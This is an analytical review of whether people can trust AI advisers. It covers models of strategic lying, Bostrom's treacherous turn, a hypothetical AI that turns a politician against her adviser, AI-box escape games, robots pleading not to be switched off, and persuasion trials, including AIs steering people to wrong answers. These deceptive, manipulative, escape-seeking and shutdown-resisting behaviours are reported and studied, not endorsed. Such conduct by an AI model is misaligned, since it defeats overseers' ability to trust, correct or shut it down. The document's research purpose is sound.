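Sobel's enemy can lie only once because the listener sees that the report was false and knows that a friend would never have made it. Most real advice is harder to judge. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose information is unreliable. When a guru's forecast fails, the public can't tell whether he lied or made an honest mistake, so he can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding him out.

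Suppose an honest adviser on economic policy is wrong 10% of the time. A dishonest adviser of the same ability deliberately reverses its advice 5% of the time, so it is wrong 14% of the time. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the adviser is honest should still be about 87% confident after a single failure. If 14 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, their confidence should still be about 80%. If 70 out of 500 are wrong, it should be down to 14%. People can therefore detect an adviser that lies at a steady rate if its record is long enough, but an adviser that notices growing suspicion can be honest for a while.

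The questions people would most want a superintelligence's advice on, such as how to avoid a war or run an economy, are mostly of this noisy kind. Nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy. A very competent adviser should make fewer honest mistakes, so each failure would be more suspicious, but only if somebody can recognise it as a failure.

High trust can make lying attractive. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models how an institution manages its reputation over many announcements. In one example, a health agency always wants the public to take precautions, but the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may be a reliable type that is honest most of the time. In the equilibrium that is best for a strategic agency, the agency always lies once its reputation is very high, and the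 public goes on believing it.

If people are nearly certain that the agency is reliable, following its warnings is still their best policy, even though they know that a strategic agency would be lying at this point. In most of the cases that Mathevet and colleagues computed, a strategic agency was less likely to tell the truth when its reputation was better. So a dishonest adviser may be most likely to exploit people's trust when it has earned the most of it.

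Even an honest adviser's record can be misleading. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, point out that the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque assume that a good adviser always tells the truth. They also describe a 2001 model in which the economist Stephen Morris dropped this assumption and found that an unbiased adviser may withhold information early on to look unbiased and have more influence later. The ministry's AI might honestly judge that it would buy drugs better than the present staff do, but keep quiet because the proposal would look like a grab for power. Advice that never benefits the adviser is therefore harder to interpret, since biased and unbiased advisers both have a motive for giving it.

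### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn is close to Sobel's story, but the two differ in what happens after the betrayal. Sobel's enemy suffers for his lie because nobody believes him afterwards. An AI that has become strong enough to take control no longer needs anyone to believe it, so the threat of losing people's trust wouldn't deter it from betraying them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines how a good record could mislead a sensible public. AI systems gradually take over driving, factory work and some military tasks. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators find that the systems made errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter control or a halt, while others call for smarter systems that will make fewer errors. Engineers build the smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. Over the decades, people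 observe that smarter AI tends to be safer.

A research team then comes close to building a machine with general intelligence. The team tests it in a confined environment, where it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it becomes more intelligent. Critics who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and whole industries and careers depend on further progress. The team lets the machine out, and it turns on them.

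The people in this story correctly conclude from decades of evidence that the trucks crashed because they drove badly, and that smarter trucks drive better. But nobody can infer from falling accident rates what a machine would do if it could defeat its makers, because no earlier machine had that ability. Investors have made a similar mistake about people, taking years of brilliant results as proof of good character.

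An AI can turn on people without ever having lied to them. Bostrom also describes an AI whose only goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to answer questions helpfully and earn the sponsor money. It gets better at both, and the sponsor is delighted. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It never hid anything or changed its goal, but it gained a new option, and its earlier good behaviour was no evidence of how it would use that option.

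A weakness of Bostrom's story is that the AI seems to go straight from harmless to cunning. An AI that improved gradually might pass through a stage in which it was capable enough to try to deceive people but not to get away with it. A child who has just discovered lying is usually bad at it. If AI develops this way, people would see failed betrayals before successful ones, and a long record covering many generations of systems would be stronger evidence of trustworthiness than the public in the story could have known. How much stronger depends on what developers do when they find a failed attempt. If they retrain the system until nobody can find another, they may have removed its tendency to deceive or only taught it to avoid getting caught.

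### The politician's adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people will have excellent reasons to believe a persuasive AI, unlike the salesman making a pitch that they tend to picture. A politician who believes a false claim from it will do so mainly because its other surprising claims turned out to be true.

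The essay describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. Her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. She has since learned to listen when it disagrees with her. Now it tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her.

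Other evidence arrives over the next month. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. A think-tank report fabricated by an AI includes graphs purporting to show that his foreign policy suggestions were consistently wrong. Constituents' emails, some of them fake, demand action on the very issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for arguments against the accusation, it shows her the weakest ones available. The accusation looks no more suspicious than the true claims the AI has brought her before, so it doesn't occur to her to investigate.

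Her main error is to treat the evidence as independent. If she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and then receives six independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal, she should be about 97% sure that he is disloyal. If all six come from the same AI, they count as no more than one, and she should be only about 14% sure. The $40 million repair bill is good evidence that the AI understands infrastructure, but it doesn't help her judge whether the AI would lie about someone who competes with it for her attention.

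The essay deliberately assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying hard to deceive and different systems cooperate with it. It assumes the AI can get most people to believe something slightly crazy, but doesn't require it to convince anyone that one plus one is three. This makes the vignette more convincing, because politicians often fall out with their advisers even when no AI is involved.

A politician who suspected all this could decide to check everything. The essay argues that people who distrust their AIs will lose out to people who trust them, because checking takes time and the advice is extraordinarily good. This is plausible, but people who check don't always lose out. Banks pay for auditors and airlines pay for inspections, even though both slow them down, and some of their less careful competitors have gone bankrupt.

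Those safeguards survive partly because ordinary failures are spread out over time. One careless bank collapses this year and another a few years later, and the other banks notice. A strategic adviser that serves every bank has reason to behave well until it can act at all of them at once. Suppose careful firms grow by 7% a year and trusting ones by 10%. After ten years, the trusting firms are about a third larger than careful firms that started at the same size, and nothing has yet shown that they were wrong.

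### The case for trusting a good record

The argument so far could be used against trusting anyone. A human adviser may also be waiting for the right moment to betray someone's trust, yet people who refuse all advice for that reason do badly. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay by a developer of decision-analysis software, argues that AI advisers could earn deep trust through "consistent, verifiable performance". Many people already defer to human intellectuals who are biased and often better at marketing than at research. An AI that was twice as good at the work and scored higher on tests of honesty and transparency would be an improvement.

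The essay also argues that people can check strategic advice. Users can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens, have it play complicated strategy games such as *Civilization*, or ask it to predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation. They can look for contradictions in its arguments, test its mathematical models and demand a detailed justification for any surprising claim. They can also compare the answers of larger and smaller versions of the model. These checks mostly measure competence, but some also make lying harder, because a false claim has to fit with everything else the AI has told people.

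AI has some advantages over human candidates for trust. A developer can put copies of a model through a thousand different temptations, each with no memory of the others, which nobody can do with a job applicant. If a strategic AI would give in to only 1% of such temptations, a thousand independent tests would have a more than 99.99% chance of catching it at least once. Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model, although they understand them only in part, and retrain the model if they find something wrong.

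The strongest argument for trust is that the AI may have no hidden aims at all. Training might reliably produce systems that just answer questions as well as they can. In the Bayesian example, good routine advice doesn't raise the ministry's confidence above 90%, but the example doesn't show that 90% was the right starting point. If the ministry had good grounds for starting at 99.9%, its confidence would stay there, and it could reasonably rely on the AI for many purposes. Those grounds would have to come from knowing how the developer trained and tested the AI, because the bed lists don't provide any.

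Relying on others also doesn't always mean losing control in a way that matters. The same essay notes that few people worry about the electrical engineering in their computers, and that leaving it to experts has served them very well. That comparison is fair for much of what AI does, but it leaves out that electrical engineers have competitors, professional standards and legal liability, and that a badly designed computer doesn't make its engineer harder to replace.

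An honest AI could also be the best source of warnings about AI. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI advisers with sound judgement would see the danger of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, and would advise against it. People who had decided to ignore all AI advice would miss the warning. The essay adds that developers have an incentive to train such concerns out of their models, and that models may also learn in training to tell users what they want to hear. Either would corrupt the advice even if the AI wasn't scheming against anyone, and users could remain pleased with it for years.

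### When a record does justify reliance

A record is a good reason to rely on an adviser in cases that resemble the earlier ones, including in what the adviser could gain by lying. The ministry can reasonably keep using the AI for bed lists, but it should treat drug purchasing as a new job for which the AI has no record. It should also treat a new version of the model as having no record, even if the product keeps its name.

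Somebody also has to find out how the advice turned out, by a means the adviser doesn't control. If the AI writes the reports by which the ministry judges its recommendations, a spotless record may show only that it writes good reports. The checking also has to continue, because an adviser that tells the truth while people check may stop once the checking ends. People needn't check everything, though. In the earlier numerical case, if they checked a random half of the recommendations, a lie would still carry an expected loss of 9.5 points, far more than the AI could gain from a false bed list.

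The ministry can learn more about honesty by watching how the AI responds to temptation. Suppose a strategic adviser would lie half the time when given a tempting opportunity. If the AI turned down five such opportunities, the ministry's confidence in its honesty would rise from 90% to 99.7%, which no number of bed lists could achieve. But the AI must believe the opportunities are real, and Bengio and colleagues found that current models regularly recognise tests. If a strategic adviser would recognise four tests in five and behave well in those, the same five results would raise confidence only to about 94%. Using a thousand copies doesn't solve this, because if one copy recognises a test, the others probably do too.

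Raising the stakes gradually can help. The essay on AI intellectuals recommends starting with an adviser about twice as good as the best people and using it to decide what to do next, and warns that one a hundred times as good might not be safe. Atakan and colleagues give a formal reason for starting small, although in their model the person with the hidden bias receives the advice instead of giving it. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with minor decisions and moves to more important ones. At each stage a biased person may give in to temptation and reveal the bias, so those who behave well gain credibility. In the final stage, however, any biased person still undetected is certain to act on the bias.

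The last decision therefore has to be one that people can recover from if it goes wrong. If a bad bed list causes the ministry a difficult week, the ministry can accept the 1.5% failure rate from the rule of three and correct errors as they appear. If it faced ten irreversible decisions with the same failure rate, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. Giving the AI the power to prevent its own replacement is an irreversible decision, and the ministry would need far better evidence for it than 200 good bed lists.

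## Experiments in which a person can release a machine or switch it off

Releasing a confined AI could be an irreversible decision of this kind, and so could leaving a dangerous one switched on. Since 2002, volunteers have acted out the decision whether to release an AI in the AI-box game, with one player as the AI and the other as its gatekeeper. Researchers have studied the decision whether to switch a machine off by asking people in a laboratory to switch off a robot that pleads to stay on.

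### The rules of the AI-box game

The two players type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Under Yudkowsky's rules, only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and she has full authority to do so. She wins if she has not released the AI when the time is up, but if she chooses to keep talking after that, the AI can still win.

The AI player may lie, make threats and promise anything within the story, but may not offer anything real, such as $100 after the game. The only real money is a stake that the players agree on beforehand. In the first games, the AI player paid the gatekeeper this stake if she held out. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but she has to keep talking.

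The AI player also controls much of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have supplied one, and within the game the cure works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can agree and skip ahead a week. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or refer the decision to a committee.

Afterwards the players announce who won and keep everything else secret, unless both agree to publish. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy is that people who read a winning argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. At least one reader reacted this way when pinkgothic (2015) described a game in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, commenting that anyone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper had done.

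### Who got out

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20, and both men let him out. The players had agreed on little beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player.

He reports his full record in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted three of these challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has never explained how he won, except to say that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way."

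Yudkowsky lost only when the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands of dollars, which suggests that high stakes strengthen resistance. Consistent with this, the one gatekeeper who let him out despite the high stakes later wrote of having planned to be indifferent to the money. But with only five games, the pattern could be chance. Even if stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

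A player known as Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in early 2013. That September he reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI against someone called SoundLogic. He played the SoundLogic game for $20, plus another $40 if he won. To find out whether he had been skilful or lucky, he then accepted the two highest bidders as gatekeepers, at $300 a game and $750 if he got out. He reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he lost both games.

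Before these two games, he put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers put them at 2% and below 1%. If his estimates had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both. His high estimate for the first game is excusable because he made it before agreeing to let the gatekeeper, Alexei, decide the facts of the story. If the AI player argued that 150,000 people die for every day of delay, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in the story's world.

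The two winners were nevertheless shaken. The second said he had recognised Tuxedage's main ploy only just in time, and partly because Tuxedage had published so much advice on playing. One winner thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the other said 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid $300 for a game had convinced themselves that they were impressed.

Datawitch (2024) describes losing as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had told the other player, a housemate called Ra, that losing was impossible. They typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, before Datawitch gave in.

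In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes losing to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. Some of the AI's proposals turned out to be illegal, and others had to wait while the gatekeeper checked with a colleague. After two hours and twenty minutes the AI was still officially in its box, but it had the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones, and nanobots of its own design in the atmosphere. This counts as a win for the gatekeeper under the rules, though it would be a catastrophe outside the game.

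### Which way the design leans

The AI got out in five of these twelve games, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it wins, because a gatekeeper who just says no for two hours has little to write about. One reader of Datawitch's post said they had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Suppose that the AI gets out in 5% of all games, and that players write up every release but only one in ten of the other games. The AI would then get out in 34% of the published games.

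Yudkowsky's five games are less affected by this problem because he reported his losses too. But three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The gatekeepers were also unusual, in that most came from online communities that discuss AI risk. A commenter on Tuxedage's wins suspected that such people give in because they are too good at taking arguments seriously. Others have suggested that a gatekeeper might lose on purpose to make the public worry more about real AI. If either suspicion is right, ordinary guards would give in less often than the gatekeepers did.

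Everyone also knows that nothing dangerous will happen if the AI gets out, which makes it easier to say yes. Several readers of Datawitch's post thought that real money would change the result. One offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they could hold out as gatekeeper. At those odds, an AI player with more than a 9% chance of winning would come out ahead on average. The offer shows that some gatekeepers are very confident, but Datawitch was very confident too.

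The pretence also weakens the AI player's position. When the AI player types out a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper has to accept it as part of the story, but no patient gets better. The engineer with the sick brother would have a real reason to plug in the cable, and no human player can give a gatekeeper a comparable one. So it is hard to say which side the pretence helps more.

Secrecy makes the results harder to trust. Outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe or agreed to pretend, although in Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic a third person read the log and confirmed that it followed the rules. A more serious problem is that nobody can judge whether the winning move would work outside the game. A real AI could learn a lot from a player who had found a way to exploit loneliness, but nothing useful from a game in which the gatekeeper gave in to be a good sport. One of the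 players in the 2024 game defended the secrecy, saying they would have talked differently if they had expected to publish.

The ban on consulting anybody probably helps the AI player a great deal. A reader of the bureaucracy game said he would answer a real AI's arguments by thinking about them overnight and asking other smart people, which the rules forbid. SoundLogic's experience suggests that a delay would also be valuable. When asked later, SoundLogic no longer thought that letting the AI out had been right, and described the episode as a phase that had lasted quite a while. A laboratory could require a week between deciding to open the box and opening it, during which such a phase might pass, but in the game the AI player can skip the week.

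Other features make escape harder than it would be in reality. The persuader is a human, not a superintelligence, and has a few hours, while a real AI might have months. Tuxedage lost at least one game that he believed he would have won with more time. He had more tactics ready, but Alexei had to leave when the session ended. Datawitch tried to imagine guarding a superintelligence as a job, in eight-hour shifts, and lost any remaining hope of holding out.

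Having a language model play the AI could remove several of these problems. It could play against hundreds of paid gatekeepers under the same rules, and researchers could publish every result. They could also vary the stakes, or allow half the gatekeepers to phone a colleague. No such study seems to have appeared by late 2026, although suitable models have been available for years.

### Robots that ask to stay on

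The robot experiments are better controlled than the box games, but the persuader is much weaker. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, recruited 49 people, most of them connected with a Dutch technical university. Each played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot suggested clever moves to some participants and stupid moves to others, and its manner was either polite or pushy.

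The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off at the end, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to do it, the robot began pleading to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 people whose results the researchers could use switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had been stupid and pushy. Bartneck and colleagues urge caution, since each group had only 8 to 11 people. The robot pleaded with everyone, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference the pleading made. By the rule of three, finding no refusals among 38 people is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 8%.

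In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether the robot pleaded to stay on. The 85 participants with usable data, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid of the dark.

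| What the robot did | Left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pleaded | 13 of 43 (30%) | 10.0 seconds |
| Stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2%) | 4.7 seconds |

Because the sample was small, the true share of people who would leave a pleading robot on could be from about 19% to 45%, but the difference between the groups is too large to put down to chance. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two were curious whether it would go on interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

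The robot's earlier friendliness mattered less than the researchers expected. Half of the participants met a robot that joked and talked about its birthday, and the other half met one that stuck to business, but the number who left it on did not differ significantly between the groups. People who switched off a pleading robot hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when it had been businesslike until then. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden outburst confused them. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch it off whatever the robot did.

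Nobody spared Bartneck's robot, while almost a third of participants spared Horstmann's. The robots and the participants differed, but the instructions may also explain the gap, because Bartneck's participants were ordered to act and Horstmann's could choose. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment that also suggests that instructions matter. In this version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, an experimenter urged people to give a robot electric shocks. They felt sorry for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage. A firm rule about when to switch an AI off may therefore protect people better than leaving the decision to the operator's feelings, though it won't help if the AI has already persuaded whoever gives the order.

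People had no reason to fear leaving the robot on in either experiment, since it would only have stayed on a table, using a little electricity. So 30% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would leave on a machine they believed to be dangerous. But these people gave way to a few scripted words that were the same for everyone. The words weren't based on any information about them, and the script contained no offer and no second argument in case the first failed.

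People can feel uneasy about switching off a machine that doesn't object. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm followed their movements. The students then switched the arm off. When the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, most students said it was as if the robot had died. When the arm first folded slowly inward, most said it had gone to sleep. A company could use this effect to make its machines easier or harder to switch off.

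Oberlender and Erel also describe a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people who viewed robots favourably were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. This finding and Horstmann's result about negative attitudes are an argument for choosing operators who don't much like robots, though AI companies mostly hire people who like the technology.

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with a modern chatbot either. The closest parallel is an experiment on leaving a conversation, reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Participants chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell message and received either a plain goodbye or a manipulative reply copied from real apps. In the manipulative replies, the bot begged the user to stay, demanded to know where they were going, ignored the farewell or implied that the user needed permission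 to leave.

All six kinds of manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). Some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out. Staying to complain isn't obeying, and the participants gave up only a little time. But extra time helps a persuader, as Tuxedage found when Alexei had to leave. Some users have gone further and campaigned to stop a company from retiring a chatbot, though it is hard to tell what motivated them without a comparison group.

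The box games and the robot studies are good evidence that some people will give in to a persuader of human ability or less, but poor evidence about a trained group with real reasons to be afraid, because every gatekeeper and participant decided alone. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee, but said he didn't have time to do it himself. If three people each had a 30% chance of sparing a pleading robot, and any one of them could switch it off, it would stay on less than 3% of the time, unless one person's pity influenced the others.

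## Randomised trials of AI persuasion

Researchers have also tested real AI persuaders, rather than human players and scripted robots, on tens of thousands of people. Nearly all of these trials test an easier task than escape, such as changing someone's mind about a public policy.

In the usual design, volunteers from an online panel read a policy statement and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk to an AI that tries to persuade them to agree with the statement, and the rest, the control group, to talk to an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on the scale.

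Researchers need the control group because people's ratings of their beliefs can change even when nobody argues with them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and rate how sure they were of it. Belief in the theory fell by 1.4 points among those who then chatted with an AI about a topic such as cats and dogs, and by 14.6 points among those whose AI argued against the theory. The arguments therefore account for about 13 points of the larger drop.

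### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the toughest comparison with human persuaders so far. In four experiments, 6,923 listeners had 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI. The first three used ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or one of several leading AI models.

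The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations in their careers.

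| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI models moved listeners by about 13 percentage points. Of the listeners who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

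These averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader. The highest estimate for a human was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI in the same experiments. Most persuaders had only about 8 to 25 conversations each, so the statistical method pulled unusual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

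The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. The direct estimate of their improvement was only 1.0 percentage point, small enough to be due to chance.

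Agreeing with a policy costs nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had once raised more than £800,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Of these trials, this one comes closest to persuading people to act against their own interest. But most people already approve of helping children and can spare 21 pence, whereas an AI's guard would have to break a rule she had agreed to keep.

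### The volume of claims

The AI had an obvious advantage in speed, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI models to messages of about human length and made them wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

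The restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI outperforms the human persuaders largely because it can supply more information in the time available.

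An earlier and larger trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade in different ways, such as by telling stories, appealing to the listener's morals or providing plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, against 8.3 pp for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion.

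The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation, though. By the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made 12 and did no better, so each human claim seems to have been more persuasive. Costello and colleagues also told one AI to keep its replies as short as possible, which halved their length and cut the claims by a third. Its effect on conspiracy beliefs was not detectably weaker, although the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. When they told another AI to persuade without any evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, against 10.9 for the ordinary version. Facts clearly matter, but adding more after the first dozen or so may make little difference.

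Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". People who heard more false claims felt they had learned just as much as those who heard fewer. In the 2025 trial, claims tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive conditions. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

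However, the falsehoods don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So an AI that wanted to escape human control might have little need to lie.

A laboratory could limit how much its AI writes and how fast. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, these limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

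### A review that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans persuaded about equally well. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

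Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. The reviewers stopped searching in May 2025, and 5 of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several years old. The format probably matters as much. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single written message and couldn't reply. A human writer can spend an afternoon on 200 words that an AI writes in two seconds, so the AI loses the speed advantage that won it the later contest. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

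The reviewers' own analysis fits this account. After they allowed for the model and the topic, AI did worse compared with humans in single messages than in conversation. But they were estimating five effects from 12 data points and warned that the result might not hold up. In the more recent *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans written texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, though tailored to each reader, changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

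The review and the 2026 trial are therefore compatible. AI persuades about as well as people when both write at the same length and speed, and better when it can answer at length in a live conversation, which is the kind of conversation a person guarding an AI would have with it.

### Steering people to wrong answers

Most trials can't show whether the AI misled people, because they use topics with no correct answer, such as housing policy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. (The first version listed Philipp Schoenegger as lead author.) Participants answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them to choose particular answers. For each question,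 a random draw determined whether the partner would argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

| Chat partner | Correct answers when the partner pushed the right one | Correct answers when the partner pushed the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude | 82% | 55% |

Claude helped participants more than the human persuaders did when it was honest, and harmed them about twice as much when it was deceptive. Participants knew their partner's help "may or may not be helpful", and believing a falsehood cost them money, so they had more reason to be careful than people in an opinion survey. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested later, was no more persuasive than the humans overall but was still better at misleading people.

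Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to its use of words that express great certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern and found that their AI models used fewer such words than the humans did. So even if confidence explained Claude's advantage in the quiz, it doesn't seem to explain AI persuasion in general.

The quiz takers also learned to resist Claude more as the quiz went on. On the first question, Claude persuaded people to choose its answer about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders did, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73% before.

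This is encouraging for anyone who has to judge an AI over a long period, but the task made Claude easy to catch. Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions that people could often answer for themselves. A strategic adviser like Sobel's enemy would have answered nine questions correctly and lied on the tenth.

### Larger models and better training

The best evidence on how much more persuasive a far more capable AI would be comes from the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested models ranging from small open ones to the largest then available. The persuasive effect grew by about 1.6 pp for every tenfold increase in the computation used in a model's initial training. If that trend continued, a model with a million times that computation would gain about 9.5 pp, which is a lot in an election but far short of mind control.

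The trend line may be a poor guide even to the near future. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 pp, more than two models that were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by about 3.5 pp, a bigger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. This further training evidently matters more than size, and nobody has a similar trend line for its effect.

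The same trial tested whether knowing the listener helps, which is one premise behind the claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out of human control. The researchers gave some models details such as the person's age, politics and stated reasons for their opinion, and this increased persuasion by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A machine that had talked to one guard every night for weeks would know far more about her, so the result is stronger evidence against the power of targeted political advertising than against such a machine's ability to persuade her.

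The second premise is that an AI can search among many possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues had models draft at least 12 versions of each reply and trained another model to pick the one likely to persuade best. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 pp. One open model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only about 0.6 pp, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Searching helped, but there was no sign of a rare message that works far better than the rest. However, twelve or twenty drafts is a very small search compared with the million imagined earlier.

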